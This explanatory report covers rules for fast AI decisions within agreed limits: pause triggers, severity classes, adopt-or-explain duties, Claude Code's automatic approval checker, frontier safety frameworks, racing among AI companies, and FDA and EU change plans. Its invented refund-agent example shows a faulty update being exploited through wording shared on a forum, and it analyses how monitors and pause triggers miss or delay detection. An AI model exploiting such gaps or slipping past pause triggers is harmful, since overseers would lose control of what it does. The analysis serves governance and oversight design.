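# Pause triggers, severity classes and adopt-or-explain duties for fast AI decisions within agreed limits

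## Standing permission and the three kinds of rule that limit it

An organisation gives a standing permission when it approves a described kind of change or action once, in advance, instead of approving each instance. Under the alternative, fresh approval, a person or committee decides on each change or action before it happens. Fresh approval is poorly suited to AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to act, such as by running code or sending payments. An agent can take many actions a minute, and its maintainers may update it weekly or daily.

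A standing permission needs limits, and this report covers three kinds of rule that set them. A pause trigger is a condition, stated in advance, that requires a named activity to stop. A severity class is a grade for an incident, hazard or capability, and it determines who must act and how soon. An adopt-or-explain duty requires a decision-maker to carry out a recommendation or give written reasons for rejecting it.

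These rules apply both to people's decisions about whether to release or change an AI system and to the system's own actions, such as paying a refund or deleting a file. The two are easy to confuse, but people may make a few decisions a week while the system makes thousands a day. Stopping one kind also doesn't stop the other. The current version keeps running when only updates are halted, and a faulty update can still go out next week when only the system's actions are halted.

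### How fresh approval fails

Software teams usually ask a second developer to review a change before it goes in, so their records show how approval is affected when AI tools increase the number of changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized software company whose technology chief had told engineers to double their output with AI. By April 2026 the volume of changes had grown 3.1 times and the pool of reviewers only 1.5 times, which doubled the load on each reviewer. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer's silent approvals roughly doubled. AI-written changes also took longer to get through review.

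It is less clear whether the loss of approvals did harm. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, so some of the lost approvals may have added little. He and colleagues caution, however, that this measure misses outages and code that becomes hard to maintain.

Reviewers elsewhere describe the same pressure. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at one large company. Among those who could compare with the time before AI-written code, 56% found it harder to keep up with the volume and 22% found it easier. In the same group, 47% reported an increase in reviews less thorough than they wanted, and 19% reported a decrease. One interviewee said of colleagues, "they want an approval, they don't want a review". These are self-reports, and about 9% of the people invited gave usable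 answers. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged changes made jointly by a person and an AI tool received no outside review or comment.

When the system itself acts, requests for approval come faster and users are more likely to start approving them out of habit. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI developer Anthropic, long asked its users by default to approve each action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests. Most requests were probably harmless, so that figure alone proves little about habit. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor run a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. In each session, the vendor replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command, which never ran. Testers refused 13.6% of these commands overall, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after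 50 or more earlier requests. An automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these numbers to justify making the checker the default, and the testers worked in a practice environment where errors had no consequences for them. People guarding their own code may do better. In real use, users reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits for approval. They seem to read requests that are uncommon and large enough to justify the effort, which is a reason to direct their attention to the terms of a permission and to exceptional cases.

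Experienced users already work somewhat in this way. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of the agent's turns compared with 5% for newer users. They had moved from approving each step to watching and intervening when needed. That suits work that someone can undo. Anthropic had a Claude model classify agent actions on its public service, and the model classified only 0.8% as irreversible.

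Delay can itself cause harm. DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, which draws on the software-research group's 2019 survey, links approval by outside boards to slower delivery and reports no evidence that it lowers the share of changes that fail. DORA's explanation is that teams facing a slow board save up their changes and release them in larger batches, which do more damage when they go wrong. The survey predates AI agents, but this mechanism does not depend on who wrote the code.

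### The parts of a permission and of its limits

A usable permission states who may act, what they may do and under what conditions. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language*, a guide for customers who set rules for agents on Amazon's cloud service, uses those headings and gives the example of an agent that may process refunds under $500. In the AWS system an action is forbidden unless some rule permits it, and a prohibition overrides any permission for the same action. AWS also tells customers to avoid words such as "reasonable", which a program cannot test the way it can test whether a transfer is below $10,000.

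Standing permission is older than AI agents. ITIL, a widely used body of guidance on running IT services, includes it as the "standard change". Metro State's *Change Enablement*, a university's rulebook, exempts standard changes from a new assessment each time. ServiceNow's *Change types* requires them to be low in risk, follow repeatable steps and have a proven history of success. An update to an AI system meets the last requirement less easily than a routine server restart, because the same release steps can deliver a model that behaves differently from the one before.

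A pause trigger has five parts:

- a measured quantity
- a threshold
- an activity that stops
- a person or program that stops it
- a restart condition, meaning what someone must show, and to whom, before the work resumes

Claude Code has a small pause trigger. When the automatic checker blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the program stops approving actions automatically and goes back to asking the user. The first four parts of this trigger are clear, but Anthropic's announcement does not state the fifth, which is what must happen before automatic approval resumes. Without that part, people have to decide under pressure, when they most want the work to restart. The program also falls back on manual approval, which performed poorly in Anthropic's test, though a user who has just seen several blocks may be more alert than a tester who has seen none.

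A severity class needs criteria, a deadline and an owner. The criteria work best when they depend on facts that can be established quickly, such as money lost so far, because the class matters most in the first hours, when people know least. The deadline runs from discovery. The owner is one named post, because people who share a duty can each assume that someone else is handling it. Classifying an event doesn't have to stop anything, and a pause can begin before anyone has classified its cause.

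An adopt-or-explain duty needs an adviser, a deadline for answering the advice, a set form for the reasons and someone to read them. The form keeps "we considered this" from passing as a reason. If refusals are filed unread, refusing takes little effort. The comply-or-explain duty in company-governance codes differs in that it concerns a published standard and the organisation owes its explanation to the public.

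The instruments differ in how much judgement they allow. Once a pause trigger fires, the activity must stop, and nobody decides whether it should. An adopt-or-explain duty leaves the choice with whoever already had it but requires them to put it in writing.

### Where the AI version comes from

AI companies first wrote rules of this sort for release decisions. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, METR proposed the idea in 2023 and the first company policy followed that September. Such a policy, here called a frontier safety framework, links capability thresholds (stated levels of model ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary) to decisions to proceed or stop. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one. METR counted nine with conditions for halting deployment and eight with conditions for halting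 development.

In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the idea, described the general form of an if-then commitment, a term he credits to an earlier paper. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or development until they are. His main example is a model that could advise a novice on building a chemical or biological weapon. He calls that capability the tripwire, and in a note he suggests defining it as the point where a person with perhaps $50,000, six months and no deep expertise would have a better than 10% chance of success. A developer whose model reached that point could deploy it only if a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and could store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer unable to meet both conditions should neither deploy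 nor keep the model.

Karnofsky finds the rule attractive partly because people who disagree about how soon such a model will arrive can still agree on the rule. Those who expect the model never to arrive are committing to little more than testing.

The capability is hard to measure directly because a conclusive test would mean making and releasing a weapon. Developers therefore use easier tests and leave a margin by acting when the results suggest that the capability is near. Karnofsky also allows for an escape clause that lets a company drop the commitment if a rival that ignores such rules is close to building a more capable model. He concedes that the approach suits some risks poorly, especially those that build up through many small incidents. An agent that handles money all day produces incidents of this kind.

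### The refund agent

Suppose an online retailer runs an AI agent that answers customers and pays refunds. The figures are invented, though the $500 limit follows the AWS example. The retailer's rules fit in one table.

| Rule | Condition | What follows | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission: payments | Refund under $500, order less than 90 days old, money returns to the card that paid | Payment without approval | The agent |
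| Permission: updates | One a week, after passing a test set of 400 past cases | Release without approval; return to an earlier version at any time | Product team |
| Pause trigger 1 | Refunds in a clock hour reach three times the four-week average for that hour | Payments stop. Restart: at most one error in 50 trial decisions on waiting requests | Payment program stops; finance duty manager checks the trial |
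| Pause trigger 2 | Five or more wrong refunds in a weekly random sample of 200 | Updates stop. Restart: a written cause, and a pass on new test cases built from the errors | Head of support stops; finance director checks the evidence |
| Severity class 3 | One cause, under $1,000 in wrong refunds | Fix within five working days | Product team |
| Severity class 2 | One cause, $1,000 to $10,000 | Response within four hours | Head of support |
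| Severity class 1 | One cause, over $10,000, or any payment outside the permission | Response within one hour | Chief operating officer |
| Adopt-or-explain duty | The fraud analyst makes a written recommendation | Within five working days, adoption or a refusal that names the disputed fact and the alternative | Head of product answers; finance director reads |

In an ordinary week, the agent pays 6,000 refunds averaging $40. A person who spent a minute approving each one would need 100 hours. An employee decides another 30 requests, for $500 or more, one by one. Tuesday's update passes its tests and is released. The busiest hour reaches 1.6 times its average, well below the trigger. The agent refunds nine orders twice, a class 3 incident that costs $380, and the product team fixes the fault on Thursday. The fraud analyst recommends an extra check on accounts less than a day old, and the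 head of product adopts it. Friday's sample contains two wrong refunds.

A steady error rate of 1% would produce an average of two errors in a sample of 200. At that rate, chance alone would produce five or more errors about one week in twenty, so pause trigger 2 will cause two or three pauses a year when nothing has gone wrong. Raising the threshold from five to seven would cut these false alarms to one every four or five years, but it would also miss more events. If the true error rate doubled, a threshold of five would catch the change in 37% of weeks, compared with 11% for a threshold of seven.

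The bad week begins with an update at six on Tuesday evening that changes how the agent reads delivery records. The update passes the test set, which contains no orders that arrived in several parcels. The agent now accepts any claim that one parcel is missing. Hourly refunds run at 1.4 times their average through the night and the next morning, and no trigger fires. On Wednesday afternoon, somebody posts the wording that gets a refund on a shopping forum. At 2.40, refunds for that hour pass $7,500, when a full hour usually totals $2,500, and the payment program stops all payments.

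Every wrong refund was under $500 and within the permission. The head of support first counted $3,000 in losses and opened a class 2 incident. By evening the count had reached $17,200, which raised the incident to class 1 and gave the chief operating officer an hour to respond. About two thirds of the money was lost before the forum post, too slowly to set off the hourly trigger. Lowering that threshold to 1.4 would have stopped the agent in the ordinary week as well. A separate trigger on the daily total would work better, because a single busy hour raises that total much less than wrong refunds that continue all day.

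The product team restores the previous version that night, as its permission allows. On Thursday morning the agent makes 50 trial decisions on waiting requests without paying them. The duty manager finds one error, and payments resume at eleven, after honest customers have waited up to 20 hours for their money. Friday's sample contains 11 wrong refunds, so updates stop too. The agent keeps paying refunds on the old version, but its maintainers may not release a new one until the finance director has seen a written explanation of the cause and a passing result on the multi-parcel cases.

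The fraud analyst recommends a cap of two refunds per customer per month. The head of product refuses in writing within the five days. By his count, the cap would have caught 3% of honest customers last quarter, while the analyst had assumed almost none. He proposes asking for a photograph of the opened parcels instead. The adopt-or-explain duty doesn't let the finance director overrule him, but his answer gives her a number to check and an alternative to ask about next month.

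## What theory says about fixing a rule in advance

When the payment program stopped the retailer's refund agent, honest customers waited up to 20 hours for their money. A manager free to decide that afternoon might reasonably have restarted payments sooner. Economists have long argued about whether to leave such a choice open.

### Why a good plan fails on the day

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the standard argument for fixing a rule in advance. One of its examples is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. Once houses are there, however, it is best to protect them with dams and levees. A government may announce that it will never build levees, but if it stays free to decide later, people will not believe it. They build houses, and the government then builds the levees. Each decision is the best one available at the time, but the outcome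 is worse than if a law had banned building there.

Economists call this time inconsistency: the action that was best to promise is no longer the best one to take when its date arrives. The reason shows up in a model with two periods. People make a choice *x* in the first period, and the policymaker sets a policy *p* in the second. Since *x* depends on what people expect *p* to be, the policy affects welfare by two routes:

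effect of *p* = effect of *p* with *x* already fixed + (change in *x* from expecting *p*) × (effect of *x* on welfare)

A policymaker who decides in the second period ignores the last term because *x* has already happened, whereas one who could bind herself in the first period would count it. The two would choose the same policy only if that term were zero. This difference arises even though Kydland and Prescott's policymaker knows the effects of each policy and shares society's aims.

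Release decisions at an AI company can go the same way. Suppose the company says it will not release a model above some capability threshold until certain safeguards exist. The safeguards would cost a product team $300,000, and a pause would cost it $1 million. The team will start the work early only if it thinks the chance of an enforced pause is above 30%. If it expects a waiver, it will not start early, and on launch day the safeguards will be months away, customers will be waiting, and a waiver will look sensible. Schaumburg and Tambalotti (2003), in *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy*, treat credibility as a matter of degree in much this way. Their policymaker makes the best plan and then breaks it with a fixed probability, with full commitment and full discretion as the two extremes.

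A little evidence suggests that AI companies respond to their own rules. Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment quotes Anthropic as saying that its security and safety teams had to greatly expand hiring to have safeguards ready in time for the models that would need them. This is the company's own account, and Anthropic might have hired many of those people anyway. It has also since changed its pledge to pause.

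The argument is weaker for actions that an AI system takes itself. The refund agent prepares the same way whether or not the payment program is likely to stop it, but its maintainers and fraudsters might prepare differently. Where nobody's earlier behaviour depends on the later decision, the only arguments for a fixed rule are speed and cost.

Kydland and Prescott recommend simple rules, so that any departure is obvious, and procedures that make rules slow to change except in emergencies. For example, they suggest that Congress could pass economic policy rules that take effect only after two years. Several generations of AI models would come out in that time, but a company could still adopt a rule that a change to a pause trigger never applies to the release under discussion.

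### What an escape clause costs

The usual objection to fixing a rule in advance is that nobody can foresee every case. Some rules also turn out to be impossible to keep. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator who promises to hold the monthly risk of losing control of AI below about 1% and to delay no stage of development by more than 12 months. In Gan's scenario, the final model would carry about 57 times the permitted risk without protection, so safety research has to halve the risk almost six times. That takes at least 17 months with all computing power devoted to safety, and the schedule allows 30 months for everything. The regulator can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes. Nobody has measured that productivity, and the scenario's figures come from a forecasting group's judgements, but the difficulty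 is general. A pause trigger with a strict restart condition and a maximum pause length contains the same two promises, so the rule should state which one takes priority if they conflict.

An escape clause lets the decision-maker depart from the rule in exceptional circumstances. Obstfeld (1991), in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, studied governments that promise a fixed exchange rate but may devalue in a crisis. In his model, a well-designed clause can do better than either a rate that never changes or complete freedom. But the clause also does harm in years without a crisis. Workers who think a devaluation is possible ask for higher wages, and if none comes, real wages are too high and unemployment rises. High unemployment then makes devaluation more tempting. The same clause can therefore end up being used rarely or often, depending on which people expect. Frequent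 use can be far worse than having no clause.

A product team that expects waivers would behave like Obstfeld's workers. It would leave no slack in its launch dates, so every pause would look exceptional. Obstfeld also finds that a policymaker will apply the clause as designed only if the penalty for misusing it falls on the policymaker personally, for example as a salary cut, rather than on society as a whole. Damage to a company's reputation when an executive waives a pause is therefore not enough unless the executive loses something too.

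Narrow wording helps, as does giving the decision to someone else. *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2016) describes how Germany tightened the clause allowing exceptions to its budget rule. Until 2010 the government could exceed the limit during a "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium". The later clause covers natural disasters and unusual emergencies outside the government's control, and parliament must approve both the use of the clause and a plan for working off the excess.

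Lohmann, who writes on monetary institutions, observes that some breaches of a rule undermine an institution's credibility while others pass without anyone caring enough to object. How much waiving a pause damages credibility therefore depends partly on who finds out, which is a reason for publishing waivers.

### What approval and pauses cost

Making a rule credible is worthwhile only if the rule is good. A comparison with invented figures shows when it would be. A company makes 1,000 updates a year to its AI systems, and two of them are harmful. Fresh approval costs $2,000 per update and catches 80% of the harmful ones. A pause trigger catches 70%, also fires on 0.5% of harmless updates, and costs $50,000 each time it fires. We assume for now that when the trigger catches a harmful update, it does so before any damage occurs. Each harmful update that is missed does $500,000 of harm.

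| Yearly cost | Fresh approval | Standing permission with a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | $2,000,000 | none |
| Pauses | none | 6.39 × $50,000 = $319,500 |
| Missed harmful updates | 0.4 × $500,000 = $200,000 | 0.6 × $500,000 = $300,000 |
| Total | about $2.2 million | about $0.62 million |

The trigger costs less than a third as much. In an average year it catches 1.4 harmful updates and fires on 4.99 harmless ones, so only about 22% of pauses are justified. It fires on just one harmless update in 200, but harmless updates outnumber harmful ones 499 to 1. Staff will see most pauses as mistakes and will press for a looser threshold or a waiver, even though the rule saves the company about $1.6 million a year.

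Approval is cheaper than the trigger when each missed harmful update does more than about $8.4 million of harm. The trigger saves $1.68 million a year in reviews and pauses but misses 0.2 more harmful updates a year than approval does, and dividing the first figure by the second gives this break-even point. If one in 50 updates were harmful instead of one in 500, the break-even point would fall to about $0.53 million.

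Severity classes are useful because they let a company treat some updates differently from others. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 updates change something serious, such as which accounts an agent can draw on. One of the two harmful updates is among those 50 and would do $20 million of harm. The other would still do $500,000.

| Policy | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Trigger for all updates | $6.47 million |
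| Approval for all updates | $6.10 million |
| Approval for the grave 50, trigger for the rest | $4.52 million |
| Approval and then a trigger for the grave 50, trigger for the rest | $1.74 million |

Sending only the grave updates back for fresh approval works better than applying either policy to every update, and keeping the trigger as a backup after approval saves far more. The last figure assumes that reviewers and the trigger fail independently. It would be too low if both tended to miss the same faults, as the retailer's test set and hourly trigger did with multi-parcel orders. The severity class also has to be based on what an update could damage, because nobody can count losses before a release.

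The comparison assumes a generous catch rate for approval. Approval's only advantage is that it catches 80% of harmful updates, while the trigger catches 70%. If overloaded reviewers caught only 70%, the trigger would be the better choice at any level of harm. In Anthropic's test of its coding agent, people refused far fewer than 70% of the dangerous commands, though approving single commands is a different task from reviewing an update. Reviewers should do better with one grave update a week than with 20 updates a week.

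Halac and Yared reach a similar arrangement from different premises. In their model, a division manager knows more than head office about what a project needs but wants to spend too much, much as a product team knows its update best but is keen to release it. Head office can verify a manager's claim at a cost. If that cost is low enough, the best rule lets the manager choose freely up to a limit and verifies any request above it. Verifying every request is never best, however low the cost. The checks above the limit also restrain managers whose needs fall below it, because nobody can claim an exceptional need without proving it.

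When verification costs more, it can be better to check only middling requests, but head office must stick to decisions that it would later want to revise. If it can't commit to that, the simple limit is best whenever verification is worth having. In *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements*, Beshkar and Bond (2017) find the same structure in world trade rules, where governments set tariffs freely below an agreed cap and must show special circumstances to exceed it. Halac and Yared assume that a check reveals the whole truth, but no review of an AI update does.

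### Harm done before the stop

A trigger reacts to something that has already begun. The number of actions that a faulty system takes before it stops, its exposure, is

exposure = action rate × (detection time + stopping time)

An agent that sends 100 payments a minute, with ten minutes to detection and two more to stop, sends 1,200.

In the retailer's bad week, the agent first lost roughly $575 an hour for about 20 hours, or $11,500. After the forum post it lost money about 15 times as fast, but the trigger fired within 40 minutes, which limited that loss to $5,700. The slow fault did more damage because nobody detected it. If some other trigger had caught it after six hours, the loss would have been about $3,450, and the forum post would have come too late to add to it.

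Each term in the formula can be reduced separately. Capping the action rate is the most dependable way to limit the loss, because it works even before anyone notices a fault. Stopping time is easy to overlook, and it includes the time needed to deal with payments already on their way and copies of the agent on other machines.

Exposure also weakens the case for triggers in the cost comparison. The break-even point falls from $8.4 million to about $4.9 million if a harmful update has done a tenth of its damage before the trigger catches it, and to about $1.9 million if it has done half. Some actions do all their damage at once, such as deleting the only copy of a database or publishing a dangerous model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which anyone can copy). A trigger that fires afterwards prevents nothing, so these actions need fresh approval or an outright ban even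 when they are rare.

### False alarms from repeated checks

Detecting a problem sooner usually means checking more often, and each check can raise a false alarm. If a daily check has a 1% chance of firing when nothing is wrong, and the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 26% over 30 days (1 − 0.99³⁰) and 97% over a year.

This can undo the comparison above. Suppose the 0.5% false-alarm rate applied to each day rather than each update, and the company watched every update for a week. About 3.4% of harmless updates would then cause a pause, and the company would have about 36 pauses a year instead of six. The trigger's total cost would rise to $2.09 million, barely below the cost of approval.

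Clinical trials have the same problem, because researchers want to stop early if a drug is plainly working or doing harm. A trial that tests its results five times, each time accepting a 5% risk of a false positive, has an overall risk of about 14%. The overall risk would be 23% if the tests were independent, but each test reuses the earlier data. The standard remedy is a stopping boundary, a threshold for each test that researchers fix before the trial to keep the overall risk at 5%. Pocock's version uses the same stricter level for all five tests, about 1.6%. The O'Brien–Fleming version requires overwhelming evidence at the first test and relaxes towards the usual standard by the last, so a trial rarely stops on a few early results.

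A company can apply the idea by limiting the chance of a false alarm over a period, then calculating the false-alarm rate this allows for each check. To keep that chance to 5% over 30 days, a daily check can give a false alarm on only about 0.17% of days. The retailer's hourly trigger runs 8,760 times a year, so even a 0.1% false-alarm rate would wrongly stop payments about nine times a year. Stock exchanges that halt trading after sharp price falls face the same choice of threshold.

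Unlike a trial, an AI service runs indefinitely, so its budget has to renew each month or year. Stricter checks also detect real faults later, which increases exposure. O'Brien–Fleming boundaries may therefore suit a new update badly, because they are strictest early on, when a fault that the tests missed is likely to appear.

### When rivals carry on

Besides its drawbacks inside the company, a pause during a race gives rivals time. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported in November that Anthropic had put off training its next model until at least January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay of six weeks or more "very substantial" when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in an essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). With leads that short, an escape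 clause for cases where a less careful rival is close behind could apply almost all the time.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the temptation to race among three AI companies competing for a commercial prize. Each is more likely to win the prize if it arrives early, but a catastrophe at any of them ruins all three. When they race, the most dangerous period of development lasts 18 months and carries a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, the period would last 69 months and the probability would be 6%.

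The difference comes from what each company demands in return for a month's delay. Jointly, the three would accept the month if it lowered the cumulative hazard (the monthly risks added together) by 0.25%. A company on its own requires 8.3%, or 33 times as much:

- 0.25% because later profits are worth less
- 0.5% because it counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds
- 7.5% because delay hurts its chance of the prize

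A voluntary pledge to adopt the common pace would not hold, since each company would gain by speeding up again.

These results describe a scenario, and its figures of 75% and 18 months are again a forecasting group's judgements. Gan also set the strength of the contest so that the companies would race at an assumed speed, and acknowledges that this choice largely determines how much of the gap the contest explains. The model is still useful for comparing pauses of different lengths. With Gan's fitted values, if one of three evenly matched companies paused alone for six weeks, its chance of winning the prize would fall from 33% to 31%. A year's pause would reduce it to 17%. A company that had honoured many short pauses might therefore still abandon its first long one.

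Rivals sometimes hold back instead of racing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that continuously adjust their speed in response to each other, whereas Gan's companies each choose one pace and keep it. Disaster becomes possible when the leader's capability gets ahead of a steadily rising level of safety. An outcome is stable if neither company gains by changing course alone. Racing is the only stable outcome when the risk of disaster is low, restraint is the only one when the risk is high, and either can last in between. A published pause trigger might matter most in that middle range, because it would give each company grounds to expect restraint from the other. Restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities until release, because a company that abandons restraint can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

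Conditional pledges change the game itself. Suppose that two companies' pause triggers fire in the same month, with these invented payoffs to one of them, in millions of dollars:

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 0 | −60 |
| Company continues | +40 | −20 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, continuing is better for each company whatever its rival does, so both continue and each loses 20, although both would be better off if both paused. An unconditional promise to pause exposes a company to a loss of 60 and gives its rival no reason to stop. Each company could instead promise to pause only if the other has made the same binding promise. If both make this promise, each gets 0 instead of −20. If only one does, its promise doesn't take effect and it is no worse off than before. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) also says that a conditional commitment is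 enough to overcome the dilemma and an unconditional one isn't.

A commitment can be conditional on many other parties making the same one. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* cites the American states that have agreed to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote once enough other states have agreed to do so. *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (2023) blames free-riding under the Paris Agreement partly on countries' unconditional pledges, and proposes a mechanism modelled on the states' compact. AI companies could likewise agree that their pause triggers take effect once every leading developer has signed, although competition law may restrict what rivals can agree to.

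The promise still has to bind, and in the table a company whose rival has paused would gain $40 million by breaking it, so the company must stand to lose more than that if it does. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as a course of action that an actor cannot abandon, or can abandon only at a significant loss. A commitment is credible if others believe the actor will follow through. The loss can come from damage to reputation instead of from a court. *Words are not Wind* (2023) finds that observable conditional promises, combined with reputation, sustain cooperation without an enforcer. Reputation may be too weak, though, when a single breach could decide who leads the industry.

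Retaliation is another possible penalty, but the threat of it may not be credible. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models governments that pause AI development together, with the leading country threatening to restart if another cheats. In one scenario, a race from the start of the pause carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. The leader would rather keep waiting than join such a race, so its threat deters nobody. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly. Irrevocable commitments avoid this problem, but *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that they can leave no way back in a crisis and can be used for extortion as well as cooperation.

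### When reasons carry information

An adopt-or-explain duty requires only reasons, which are informative if they are harder to give for a bad decision than for a good one.

Suppose that 70% of a manager's refusals are sound, and that she writes "we considered this and found it disproportionate" in 90% of both sound and unsound refusals. A reader who sees that sentence should still put the chance that the refusal is sound at 70%. Now suppose that she must name a fact that someone can check. She does so in 90% of sound refusals but risks it in only 30% of unsound ones. A refusal that names such a fact then has about an 88% chance of being sound, and one that doesn't has a 25% chance.

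The difference depends on the chance of a check. In Halac and Yared's model, head office can deter false claims because verification exposes them and head office then penalizes them. If a false reason saves a manager $10,000 of work and the reader checks one refusal in five, the penalty must exceed $50,000 to deter her, and if the reader never checks, no penalty is large enough. Unchecked reasons can still be informative when writer and reader want nearly the same thing, but that is when the duty is least necessary.

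Harsh penalties can backfire if they fall only on false statements. Only a specific claim can later count against its author, so a cautious manager or her lawyer will choose the stock phrase. The required form therefore has to penalize vagueness too, for example by treating an answer without a checkable fact as no answer.

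## Rules that approve changes before they are made

A standing permission for updates has to describe changes before anyone makes them. In the United States, medical device makers have a detailed legal way to do this. For example, a company that sells an AI program for reading chest scans can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise the program together with a predetermined change control plan. Updates that follow the plan then need no new application.

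### Change plans for medical devices

Congress authorized predetermined change control plans in December 2022, in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4*. FDA may approve a plan only if the device is safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a maker can't use promised improvements to justify selling an inadequate device. FDA may also require the maker to give notice when an updated device does not work as intended.

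The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). It replaced FDA's edition of December 2024, which defined the three parts of a plan:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the maker intends.
- The modification protocol gives the steps for developing, testing and releasing each change, with pass marks fixed beforehand.
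- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of the changes and the maker's plans for reducing the risks.

A plan can include updates that people prepare and ones that software makes automatically as it learns. According to Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*, a legal summary of the 2025 edition, makers should assess the risks of the planned changes individually and together.

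Plans apply to a middle range of changes. Makers only have to record smaller ones, which never needed a new application. At the other end, The FDA Group, a consultancy, lists changes that appear not to qualify: fixes for safety problems or recalls, new groups of patients, and most changes that may need new clinical data. Even within the range, FDA doesn't want a long list. The law firm King & Spalding, in *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices*, quotes a draft for all types of device under which a plan should contain "only a few, specific modifications". *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) lists support for new equipment, retraining the model and slight changes to the intended use among the acceptable changes.

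One program already operating under such a plan is IMVARIA's Fibresolve, which the FDA authorised in 2024. It analyses chest scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version. The first version used only the scan. The second adds another model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and the program falls back on the first version when those details are missing.

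The plan required the second version to meet the original device's targets and to be no more than 10 percentage points worse than the first version. The team ran both on the same 300 patients, of whom 83 had the disease. The first version detected 34 of them and the second detected 37. Among the other 217 patients, the first correctly cleared 188 and the second 191. These gains are small enough to be due to chance, but the plan did not require an improvement, and the second version passed.

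Given the statistical uncertainty in this test, an update that appeared to detect about five percentage points fewer cases could also have passed under the 10-point margin. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues say in one place that an update is compared with the prior version and in another that it is compared with the originally authorised one. These are the same for a second version, but a third version compared only with the second could lose another five points.

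The original targets would stop such a slide. One is to detect significantly more than 30% of cases. With 83 cases, this takes at least 33 detections, and the first version made only 34. A fixed minimum therefore protects against repeated small losses much better than a margin measured from the last version.

The usefulness of the minimum depends on the test patients, though. Registries and clinical trials collected these cases between 2005 and 2018, so testing on them can't show how the program handles newer scanners or a changing population. If the maker tests every candidate on the same 300 patients, it may also choose versions that happen to suit those patients. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues, some of whom work for IMVARIA, acknowledge that their study is not an independent validation.

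The maker of a new device often gains clearance by showing that it is equivalent to a device already on sale. Congress's 2022 provision requires this comparison to use the older device as FDA authorised it, before any changes made under its plan, so a series of updates to one product can't lower the standard for the next.

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that only 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had a plan, and 15 of those 28 were in radiology.

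Outsiders can't easily judge what these plans permit. *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, a review of the guidance, reports that FDA recommends publishing a summary of the planned changes, test methods and performance requirements. The count of 28 doesn't show whether the plans' public summaries contain those details. In the wider set of 168 device summaries, only 46% gave the sex, race or ethnicity of the patients in the supporting data. Readers of the others can't tell whether the maker tested the device on patients like those it will serve. Fibresolve's full design and training procedure are proprietary.

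### The European versions

American law leaves AI in medical devices to a specialist agency, while the EU has a general rule in Article 43(4) of its AI Act. The provider of a high-risk AI system must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. But for systems that continue to learn after release, a change does not count as substantial if the provider determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

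The provider's description of planned changes must cover changes in performance as well as changes to the system. An assessor can then compare later results with the description, but Article 43(4) sets no limit on the total change. A provider that describes its plans broadly could make many small changes without a new assessment.

It also matters who reviews the description of permitted changes. An FDA plan takes effect only after the agency has reviewed it. Under the AI Act, providers of many high-risk systems, including those for hiring and education, carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so nobody outside the company has to agree to the list of permitted changes before the system goes on sale.

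The EU has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Their developers can show compliance by following the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), which is voluntary and requires a full risk assessment before release. The Code allows lighter treatment for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For each risk, such as help with cyberattacks, the new model must meet three conditions:

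- The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to occur.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from a negligible margin of error.
- The developer knows of no difference in abilities, behaviour or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

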